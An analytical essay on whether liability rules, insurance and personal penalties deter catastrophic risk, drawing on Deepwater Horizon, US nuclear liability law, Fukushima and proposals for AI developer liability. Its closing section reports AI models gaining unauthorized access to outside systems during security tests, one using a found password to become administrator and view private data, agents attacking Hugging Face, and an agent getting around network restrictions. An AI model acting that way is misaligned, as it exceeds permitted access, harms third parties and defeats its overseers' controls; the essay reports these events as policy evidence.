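Researchers can rarely see how much a real company invests in safety, so *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) tested liability rules on volunteers. Each participant played a company with a 5% chance of causing an accident in each round. An accident could cost another participant money. The company could pay one token to reduce the chance to 1%.

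The experiment had six versions, with 30 participants in each. Depending on the version, the company owed nothing after an accident, owed damages after any accident, or owed damages only if it had not bought the precaution. Each rule was tested with a harm the company could pay for in full and with one it could not.

Participants bought the precaution more often when they could owe damages, and strict liability and negligence worked about equally well. Whether they could pay for the whole harm made no difference.

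This is consistent with the idea that judgment-proof companies take too little care, because the theory predicts the same result when a precaution is this cheap. The precaution reduced the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so under strict liability it was worth a token to anyone with at least 25 tokens to lose. Participants who could not cover the whole harm still had at least that much to lose.

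Similarly, the developer in the worked example stands to lose enough to justify buying the basic program but not the full one. The experiment had no equivalent of the full program, so it did not test the case in which limited assets should cause the most harm.

Liability did make less difference than the theory had predicted, because participants often bought the precaution even when they could never owe anything. But the possible victim was in the same room, and the participants had no competitors or shareholders. Managers competing with other companies may be less generous toward people they will never meet.

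### Deepwater Horizon

BP, unlike a gas station or a small driller, could pay for a very large accident. On April 20, 2010, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig that BP had hired, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill. The act makes the responsible companies pay all the costs of removing the oil but caps what they owe for other losses, such as fishermen's lost income and damage to wildlife. The cap for an offshore well was $75 million in 2010. A federal fund can pay some claims above the cap. Much of its money comes from a per-barrel oil tax that, like the fee for Michigan's fuel tanks, does not depend on how careful a company is.

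BP's total cost was about $65 billion before tax. Part of that was never subject to the cap. BP spent about $14 billion on the response and cleanup, and it later agreed to pay $4 billion in a criminal case and $5.5 billion in civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. The Oil Pollution Act also lets states impose their own liability.

The cap might still have saved BP many billions in damages, but it does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. In June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims, and in October it told a court that it would not rely on the cap. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so it would probably have lost the cap anyway.

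BP also had a business to protect. It was one of the largest producers in the Gulf and needed the government's permission to keep drilling there. A driller worth $50 million would have gone bankrupt, so it would have had no future business to protect, and the cap would have made no difference to what victims could collect from it.

BP stayed in business without a government bailout, although its market value roughly halved within ten weeks. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain why it failed to prevent the accident. The cap doesn't seem to be a good explanation either, because BP still faced unlimited cleanup costs and the loss of the well.

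On the morning of the blowout, BP sent home a crew that could have tested the cement sealing the well. The test would have cost about $128,000 and perhaps half a day of rig time, at roughly $1 million a day. With $65 billion at stake, it was worth doing if it reduced the chance of a blowout by even one in 100,000. (It might not have revealed the problem.)

The people in charge of the well may have believed it was safe, in which case a larger penalty might not have changed their decision. Similarly, the developer in the worked example drops its basic program if its managers think every risk is half its true size. The people in charge of the well also had no reason to expect a $65 billion bill, since the *Exxon Valdez* spill had cost Exxon only a few billion dollars. Or they may have cared more about the schedule, because the well was weeks late and they would not personally have to pay for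 an accident.

Earlier penalties had not prevented the accident either. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. BP set aside more than $1.6 billion for compensation, pleaded guilty to a crime and paid a $50 million fine, which was less than two hours' revenue.

This evidence does not prove that liability fails to deter large companies. There is no record of the blowouts that companies prevented because they feared the cost, and one accident is little evidence of how many there would have been with weaker penalties. BP's bill was also smaller than the $100 billion that the developer in the worked example could pay, so the case is a poor guide to a $1 trillion disaster.

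The accident may have changed other companies' behavior. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell said they would spend $1 billion on equipment to contain future deepwater blowouts. Unlike judgment-proof companies, they were rich enough to expect to pay for every extra barrel they spilled, which gave them a financial reason to limit the damage. They also wanted the government to end its ban on new deepwater drilling, and regulators soon required companies to have such equipment, so BP's bill was probably not their only reason for the spending.

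## What nuclear liability law shows

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps in advance what American nuclear operators owe for a disaster, requires them to share one another's costs, and leaves anything above the cap to Congress. Tyler Cowen brought up nuclear insurance when he asked Sam Altman who would insure AI companies, and Trout has proposed a version of the nuclear rules for AI developers.

Congress meant the act to last ten years, while the industry was new, but has extended it five times. New reactors can now join the scheme until the end of 2065.

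### Who pays after an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American reactors. According to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this coverage. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025.

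If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can add 5% if that isn't enough. The company whose reactor failed pays no more per reactor than the others. Owners contribute nothing to this shared cover before an accident, and afterwards they have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so paying in full takes almost seven years.

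Together these layers provide about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. People sometimes mistakenly assume that the government has promised to pay the rest.

Suppose one reactor does $100 billion of damage to the public:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The site's liability insurers | $0.5 billion |
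| The owners of all 95 reactors, at $165.9 million per reactor | $15.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes to pay | $83.7 billion |

If the company at fault owned only that reactor, it would pay less than 0.2% of the damage.

In return for the cap, operators are strictly liable after a severe release of radiation and must give up most of their legal defenses. Victims can also get money quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, well within their own layer. No American accident has reached the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

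The act treats contractors that run Department of Energy nuclear facilities even more generously. The department covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident. But it can fine them for safety violations, and their employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowingly and willfully breaking safety rules. Those are the kinds of penalty that can still work when the public pays the damages. (For nonprofit contractors, the fines can't exceed the fee for managing the facility.)

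### What the cap and the shared layer do to incentives

Suppose an operator owns one reactor and $10 billion of other assets. Without the act, a $100 billion accident would cost the operator all $10 billion. With the act, the operator owes $165.9 million, while victims receive $16.3 billion. The act leaves victims better off but gives the operator much less to lose.

This helps explain a long argument about whether the act subsidizes nuclear power. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, quotes the economist Geoffrey Rothwell's conclusion that there has been no direct subsidy, and says his analysis shows that the public is better protected than it would be by companies that could go bankrupt. His analysis is a good argument about compensation, but it doesn't settle whether operators take enough care.

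The shared layer weakens each company's incentive to prevent a disaster, because the other companies get part of the savings. Suppose the AI developer in the worked example is one of five similar developers, and each would owe $20 billion after a disaster at any of them. Victims would still collect $100 billion. But the basic safety program costs $400 million and would save the developer that runs it only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, so no developer would buy it on its own.

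The other four would also save $100 million each. Each developer that adopts the program saves the five a total of $500 million a year, which is more than the program costs. So they all have a reason to make one another adopt it, provided they can inspect each other and punish a company that refuses.

If nobody can do that, equal shares give operators very little incentive to reduce risk. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) criticizes the act on these grounds, because an operator pays the same whether its plant is unusually safe or badly located.

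*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) modeled how the charges would affect when a utility installed new safety equipment. The equipment cost the first buyers $17 million and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With the $5 million charge then in force, a typical utility would wait 3.81 years to install it. Raising the charge to $65 million for everyone shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. Giving utilities that installed the equipment a 30% discount on that charge shortened it to 1.65 years. These figures are calculated from assumed costs and probabilities, but they suggest that linking the payment to risk matters more than its size.

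A Senate bill of that period would have let the NRC charge safer sites less. It didn't pass, and the shares are still equal.

An operator also loses its own plant in an accident, which gives it a strong reason to prevent one whether or not its liability is capped. Three Mile Island cost the public $71 million, while the cleanup of the damaged reactor cost an estimated $1 billion. The undamaged reactor next to it stayed shut until October 1985, and until then state regulators did not let the owner earn a return on it.

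A nuclear operator has less reason to make accidents less severe than to prevent them, because a stronger containment building mostly protects people outside the plant. The government therefore has to require one.

### The nuclear peer-review institute

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of its own staff and employees of other utilities to inspect plants, grades each plant, and spreads good practices.

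The shared layer can't explain much of this, because in 1979 an accident at another company's plant would have cost an operator only $5 million per reactor. A better explanation is that operators were protecting their franchise value. They realized that an accident at one plant could lead to the closure of all of them, as the economist Catherine Hausman explains in her doctoral thesis (*Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, 2013).

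Insurance gives INPO some of its power. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up its own property after an accident. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own and which requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose insurance it needs to keep operating. But this insurance covers damage to the plant and is separate from the liability cap.

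People in the industry also say that a good INPO grade lowers a plant's premium. INPO keeps the grades confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the discount. More is publicly known about the liability insurers' own safety rating, which in 1987 could lower a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. The average premium was then about $800,000, so the best and worst plants' premiums might differ by $400,000 a year, which is small compared with the price of new safety equipment.

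INPO's best-known success was at Philadelphia Electric, whose managers had ignored its warnings. In 1988 INPO shared those warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the NRC had shut the company's Peach Bottom plant the year before, after finding that operators had slept on duty. The case shows that peers can help remove executives, though INPO might not have succeeded if the regulator hadn't stopped the plant from earning money.

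### What is the cap worth?

Without the cap on liability, nuclear operators would have to buy more insurance or bear more risk themselves. Economists have tried to estimate the cost.

| Estimate | Yearly value per reactor | How they estimated the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | $60 million before 1982, $22 million after 1988 | Insurance premiums, plus the NRC's probability for a worst-case accident |
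| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | About $2 million to $6 million after 1988 | The same method, with a different reading of the insurance contracts |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $0.6 million | Government engineering studies |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover to estimate how likely much larger losses were. Their estimate of the subsidy is lower for the period after 1988 because Congress had raised the liability cap from $560 million to about $7 billion.

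Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that the earlier estimate of $22 million was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Dividing $22 million by four and by ten gives the range in the table.

Anthony Heyes later warned against relying on either estimate. In *Regulation* magazine (2002), he called them "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed" and said the true figure might be ten times his own. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the real chance of a disaster and has set the premium accordingly, but Heyes doubted that anyone did.

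Dubin and Rothwell's 1987 paper gives a reason to share his doubt. Premiums at the time implied that serious accidents were at least 30 times as likely as the NRC believed. Either the insurance was extremely expensive to administer, or the insurers and the NRC disagreed enormously about the risk.

The figure in the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) has different problems. The office assumed that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would happen three times in every 100 million years. That averages $15,000 a year, but the office reports $600,000. It also left out accidents that kill nobody, reasoning that the $10 billion cap then in force might cover them. Three years later, the Fukushima accident in Japan caused far more than $10 billion of damage, though its radiation killed few people, if any.

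These estimates depend heavily on the assumed risk of a disaster. If an accident would exceed the cap by $100 billion, the cap is worth $100,000 a year when the yearly chance of that accident is one in a million, and $10 million a year when it is one in 10,000. By 1987, published estimates of the yearly chance of a core meltdown at particular plants ranged from 0.0002% to 0.1%, a factor of 500.

### Has the cap made reactors less safe?

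No published study seems to isolate the liability cap's effect on safety. In 2002, Heyes found little or no hard evidence on the question. The cap has applied to every commercial reactor since the industry began, and when Congress changed it, the change applied to all reactors at once, so there is no comparison group.

Canada has a similar cap, and in the 1990s the economist Ralph Winter testified in a lawsuit against it. He was confident that accidents were more likely when operators paid only a few cents of each dollar of damage. Asked how much more likely, he said a precise estimate was impossible.

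There is better evidence on a different incentive. As states deregulated electricity from the late 1990s, utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to customers, but the new owners lost the income themselves. They also had more reason to cut costs, and critics feared they would neglect safety.

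*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that changed ownership with those that stayed with regulated utilities and found that safety improved. In the thesis version, the change of ownership reduced unplanned outages and power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. Workers' average radiation exposure fell by 18%. The estimates for these rare events are imprecise, but they rule out even a moderate increase. The reactors also produced more electricity, so the improvement didn't come from running them less.

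Before they were sold, these reactors had safety records similar to those of the others, which makes the comparison more convincing. But part of the improvement may have come from repairs that some sellers made to attract a buyer.

The liability cap was the same for both groups, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of liability. It supports the idea that owners take more care when they have more future profit to protect. But the profit motive works best at preventing faults that stop a plant from producing power.

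Hausman points out that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so her measures are useful only if they rise and fall with that risk. She also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator. Safety problems cost owners money partly because the NRC could close an unsafe plant. If a plant was about to close anyway, its owner might skip repairs.

An operator needs a license, reports safety problems to the NRC and has government inspectors permanently at its plant. This makes it very hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record comes from liability. A change in regulation might provide a test. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting many of its rules on licensing and safety oversight and hoped to finish around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. But if the changes reach every reactor at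 once, researchers will again have no comparison group.

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's nuclear compensation law of 1961 made operators strictly liable for damage, with no cap on the amount. The only exception was damage caused by extraordinary natural disasters. Operators had to arrange cover only up to a set amount, which by 2011 was ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion) per site. The law also provided for government help if the damage exceeded that amount.

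In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), couldn't compensate the victims alone. The government decided that the liability law's exception for exceptional natural disasters did not apply, and it set up a fund that gave TEPCO money for compensation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators have to repay the government over several decades. In 2012 the fund also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO in exchange for control of the company.

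Although TEPCO's liability was unlimited, the government's rescue ensured that bondholders received everything they were owed. It also partly protected shareholders, who kept their shares, although they lost most of their value. The government had little choice, because TEPCO supplied Tokyo's electricity and the victims needed someone to pay them.

Japan created a shared layer of compensation after the Fukushima accident by making other nuclear operators contribute. This came too late to give those operators a reason to inspect TEPCO.

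The Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The service calculates that the American liability cap for an accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion. Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, puts Japan's liabilities at more than 15 times the American compensation pool. Its comparison appears to include cleanup costs at the plant, which American operators insure separately.

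A government can't rule out a rescue just by removing the liability cap from its law. But one accident is too little evidence to conclude that unlimited liability makes no difference to safety, since nobody knows what TEPCO would have done under a cap.

### Would the nuclear rules work for AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier developers have strict, limited and exclusive liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The limit would keep insurance affordable. Under exclusive liability, only the developer would have to pay, which would reduce lawsuits between companies and let insurers concentrate their money on one policy. Developers would have to buy insurance for the full amount they could owe.

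Trout has a good answer to the objection that a cap encourages carelessness. A cap set well above a company's assets doesn't weaken deterrence, because the company couldn't pay more than its assets anyway, and compulsory insurance can make it pay for risks it would otherwise have ignored. Insurance would also help with developers that underestimate the danger, which are the most likely to race ahead, because they would have to pay premiums now for harm they don't expect.

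The American nuclear system is a weak test of this idea. Private liability insurance provides only $500 million of the $16.3 billion, or about 3%, and the rest comes from charges that are the same regardless of risk. Trout's proposal could work better than the nuclear rules, but because it differs from them, their record is limited evidence for it.

He suggests that a cap much above about $200 billion would do little to increase care. In the worked example, fair premiums for $200 billion of cover would be $2 billion a year with no safety program, $1 billion with the basic program and $0.2 billion with the full one. With the price of each program added, the totals are $2 billion, $1.4 billion and $2.2 billion, so the developer chooses the basic program. The full program becomes the least expensive option only when cover exceeds $400 billion. Whether a higher cap improves safety therefore depends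 on what further precautions a developer could buy.

Nuclear law also differs from Trout's proposal in making the plant's operator liable and protecting the company that designed the reactor. Trout would make the AI developer liable, because it usually knows the most about the system and can do the most to make it safe. This suits a model that the developer runs on its own computers, but it works less well when a customer downloads the model, removes its safeguards and gives it access to a power grid, because exclusive liability would mean that the customer owed nothing.

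Splitting $15 billion among 95 reactors costs about $158 million per reactor, while splitting it among five AI developers would cost each one $3 billion. Raising $200 billion would cost each developer $40 billion. Companies in a small group can monitor each other more easily, but AI developers also compete for customers. Most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost little by sharing what they knew about safety. An AI developer might give away its most valuable secrets by letting rivals inspect its training methods, and might gain customers if a rival had to shut down.

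**Knowledge of the risks.** Engineers can list the pumps and valves that would have to fail before a reactor melts, but their estimates of the probability of a meltdown still vary widely. AI developers have no comparable list, and their systems change much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so insurers' loss data will quickly become outdated. The paper recommends that insurers test systems directly (Trout's own firm insures AI risks). Testing could help with common failures, but insurers would still have to guess the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

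**Correlated failures.** A fault in one reactor rarely causes accidents at other sites, so other owners can normally help to pay for the damage, but one AI model may be running in thousands of companies. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues say that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments and that a defect at any one could spread widely. A disaster could also make governments shut down several developers just as their payments came due. Japan had a milder version of this problem. All its reactors were offline by May 2012, but the utilities that had to contribute could still charge millions of households for electricity from other plants, whereas an AI developer might have nothing else to sell. A mutual insurer owned by the developers, which the 2026 report suggests, would have the same weakness.

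**Existing regulation.** Trout thinks insurers might control AI risks more effectively than public institutions currently can, though he doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation. Nuclear power can't show whether he is right, because its insurers and INPO have always worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. American AI developers need no license to train or release a model. Under Trout's proposal, an insurer could refuse to cover a reckless developer, but that would stop the developer only if the government was willing to shut down an uninsured company.

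## Whether penalties reach the people who decide

A government fine on an AI developer takes money from its shareholders, but executives and researchers decide how long to test a model and when to release it. BP could afford to pay for the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, yet its staff sent home the crew that could have tested the well. A fine changes a decision like that only if the people making it also expect to lose something.

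A company's losses can affect its managers in several ways. Their bonuses and shares may be worth less after a disaster, and the board may dismiss whoever was in charge. Directors may insist on more testing because they would have to answer for an accident. Investors can sell their shares or vote against the directors. Managers may also worry about what colleagues and future employers will think of them.

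### Why a manager may choose differently from the owners

If the chief executive of the developer in the worked example owns 2% of the company, she pays 2% of the cost of any safety program and bears 2% of any loss. She will therefore pick the same program as the other owners.

Suppose a manager owns no shares but gets a yearly bonus equal to 0.1% of profits. The basic program costs the company $400 million a year, which cuts her bonus by $400,000. If she would lose a job worth $20 million to her in a disaster, halving a 1% yearly risk saves her only $100,000 a year on average. She would skip the program even though the owners want it.

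She would choose the program if she stood to lose at least $80 million. A regulator could add the missing $60 million by banning her from the industry and taking back earlier bonuses. Those sanctions would still hurt if the government rescued the company, because saving its shares and loans doesn't return her bonuses or lift her ban. The owners drop the basic program once they think a rescue is more than 20% likely, but the manager would still want it. (This fails if the government needs her to run the company, as Washington seemed to think Nvidia needed Jensen Huang.)

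A sanction would have to cost a manager $400 million to get them to choose the full program, and few managers have that much to lose. Changing how the company pays managers could work better, because a manager on a fixed salary gives up nothing by choosing the full program.

Dismissal is often a mild punishment. BP replaced its chief executive, Tony Hayward, within months of the spill, but he left with a year's salary of about £1 million and a pension worth about £11 million. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter and later dropped those charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offense, and a jury acquitted the other.

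Directors rarely pay either. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders who sue over poor oversight must generally show that the directors acted in bad faith. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

Investors may have little power over a developer. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and a trust elects four of its seven directors, so public shareholders can't outvote them. This protects managers from investors who want faster releases and from those who want more caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks designed for ordinary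 good governance, not AI safety, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### What bank executives had already cashed out

The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers came out ahead even after their remaining shares collapsed with the banks in 2008. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that bonuses and share sales since 2000 had brought the top five executives a total of about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman, well above the value of the shares they had owned at the start of that period. This counts against the argument, made by some commentators, that executives who lost so much could not have been gambling for their own benefit.

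The bank executives would have been even richer if the banks had survived, so these totals don't prove that they knowingly gambled. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude only that their pay may well have encouraged the executives to take too much risk.

Other researchers disagree about banks in general. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks did no better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to the owners', and that those executives had mostly kept their shares and lost heavily. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) studied 14 of the largest American financial companies and agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues, because the companies' chief executives had sold far more shares than they bought. Bhagat and Bolton recommend making executives hold their shares until two to four years after they leave.

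Anthropic's restrictions are much shorter. It listed its shares on November 19, 2026. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, while the co-founders and other large holders must wait up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Restrictions like these exist mainly to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. If a decision made in 2026 led to a disaster in 2030, the people responsible could have sold all their shares by then.

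### Taking pay back and holding managers responsible

A clawback makes a manager return pay already received. Since 2023, companies listed on American exchanges have needed a policy for recovering executive pay that was based on financial results later found to be wrong. Anthropic now needs one too, but the rule is about accounting errors, so it wouldn't apply to an executive who skipped a safety test.

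Most research on clawbacks is also about accounting. Lilian Chan and three co-authors found in 2012 that companies had to correct their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. In 2015 the same researchers found that managers had partly switched to other ways of meeting profit targets, such as cutting research spending.

After the fake accounts scandal at Wells Fargo, the bank's board canceled or took back about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay. In 2020 a regulator banned him from banking for life, and he paid a further $17.5 million. The case shows that a board and a regulator can impose large personal losses, but the regulator acted more than three years after he left.

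Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required each top manager at a bank to have a written statement of responsibilities, so that it is clear in advance who is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they have to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

One of the few cases followed a technology failure in 2018, when the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system and up to 1.9 million customers had trouble getting into them. Regulators fined TSB about £49 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. An AI law could similarly name the person who has to confirm that a test environment is secure before agents run in it.

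There is little good evidence on whether the British regime made banks safer. In a 2020 review by one of the regulators, nearly all the firms surveyed said that it had improved managers' behavior, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that. All British banks came under the regime at the same time, so researchers can't compare them with British banks outside it.

### Do penalties on companies work?

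*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, sanctions and regulation affect corporate crime. Sanctions tended to reduce it, but few of the effects were statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, lists ten of the studies as evidence on offending by companies themselves and reports no significant effect from punishment. Across the whole review, studies with weaker designs tended to show stronger effects, which is a reason to doubt the more encouraging results.

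Regulatory policy, which includes inspections and an agency's resources, showed a consistent effect, but only on individuals. A follow-up, *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 estimates from 58 studies, and regulatory policy was again the only single approach with a significant effect. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues also found that combinations of approaches reduced offending by both individuals and companies, and recommend using several kinds of intervention together. For AI, these might be inspections, warnings and fines.

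Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The review found no clear effect from penalties that were small and uncertain, so large and likely ones might still work.

### Publicity

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that publicity was an effective penalty and cost the government very little. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace safety rules, began issuing press releases about workplaces with fines above a cutoff, typically around $40,000. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike, so Johnson could separate the effect of the publicity from that of the fine.

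After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried about how their workers would respond. The American Economic Association notes in its summary that publicity may work less well where unions and local newspapers are weak.

Researchers at frontier developers are hard to replace, and OpenAI's staff once threatened to leave together. So a developer may have even more reason than a factory to worry about what its staff will think. But an AI disaster, unlike a workplace injury, would mostly hurt strangers, and employees with valuable shares may not want bad news to spread.

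Only a few companies develop frontier AI, too, so one announcement can't influence hundreds of similar companies. Journalists already report their accidents, and a regulator's press release would add most if it revealed something new, such as a test that a company had skipped. California has chosen to keep safety incident reports confidential and to publish yearly summaries without company names.

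### The cost of falling behind

The full safety program in the worked example costs $2 billion a year, but that doesn't include profits the developer might lose by releasing its models later. Suppose the owners have $1 trillion to lose, including future profits. The full program then leaves them $2.4 billion a year better off than the basic one. If the extra testing let a competitor take more than that from their yearly profits, they would choose the basic program. A penalty would have to outweigh those lost profits as well as the cost of the program.

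In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had held since 2023 to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It also said it was hard to tell when a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, that governments had done little, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

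This reasoning could be right, since a pause that only sends customers to a more reckless rival may not reduce the danger. But every developer can say the same about the others, and each would be judging its rivals' recklessness while profiting from its own decision to continue. A penalty that applied to all developers would weaken the argument, because a developer loses much less by waiting if its competitors have to wait too.

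Anthropic described the same pressure to investors in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company said its success depended largely on having the best models, and that the models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and will not slow down on its own.

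After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him saying that the company would not bend to "business or political pressure". These promises are hard to reconcile with a policy that makes a pause depend on the company's lead.

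### What the developers did in 2026

No published study appears to have measured how well developers complied with California's SB 53 in its first year. The closest evidence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their voluntary promises. The average score was a little over half of the available points overall, and 17% for protecting models from theft. A company could have taken precautions without publishing them, so the scores reflect openness as much as safety.

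In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act independently for long periods. SB 53 enforces the frameworks that companies write themselves, so a company's wording can decide whether it has broken the law.

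The companies' largest changes came after their models broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. Mills describes one model that used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and looked at private details about a person. According to Anthropic, nothing it found suggested that the models had aims of their own outside the work it had given them.

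OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had stopped outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions. By September 28, it had also shelved a model planned for October.

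Courts and regulators had not imposed a large penalty on either company for a catastrophic-risk failure before these pauses, so developers will sometimes pause without one, at least briefly. The threat of a penalty may still have mattered, because deterrence is supposed to work before anyone has to pay. Several other explanations also fit the timing.

**Liability.** The state fines are too small to explain pauses at companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Damages are a more plausible worry, since no customer shared the blame for the break-ins. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit by advocacy groups accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe. But a company worried only about lawsuits might not have published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI did.

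In June, both companies had submitted confidential draft S-1s for share offerings, which gave them a reason to look careful. At OpenAI, however, safety concerns seem to have influenced the offering instead. On September 12, Altman said that the company was delaying it because of those concerns (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He later explained that investors' short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety, according to Yeniçağ's *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*.

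Safety may not have been the only reason for that delay. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* notes that OpenAI said in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that it might stay private longer because some strategic moves would be easier as a private company. Taube's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Oura Have Delayed Their IPOs* quotes a finance professor who blames volatile markets and high interest rates for the postponed technology offerings.

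**Customers.** Businesses might leave a developer whose agents break into other companies. Anthropic disclosed its first breaches on July 30, and its revenue from July to September was still 47% higher than in the previous quarter. Growth had been much faster in the spring, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competing models and complaints about Anthropic's models. The company may have acted quickly enough to keep customers who would otherwise have left, so the revenue growth is only weak evidence that customers didn't matter.

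Johnson's study makes employee pressure a plausible explanation, since the employers in it seemed to fear their workers' reaction. Outsiders can't easily tell how much pressure employees applied at these companies.

Anthropic has seen that the government can hurt it without suing for damages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow the military unrestricted use of its models. The Pentagon also labeled the company a security risk. The dispute was about limits Anthropic had set on its models, so developers could have learned from it to obey the government without becoming more careful.

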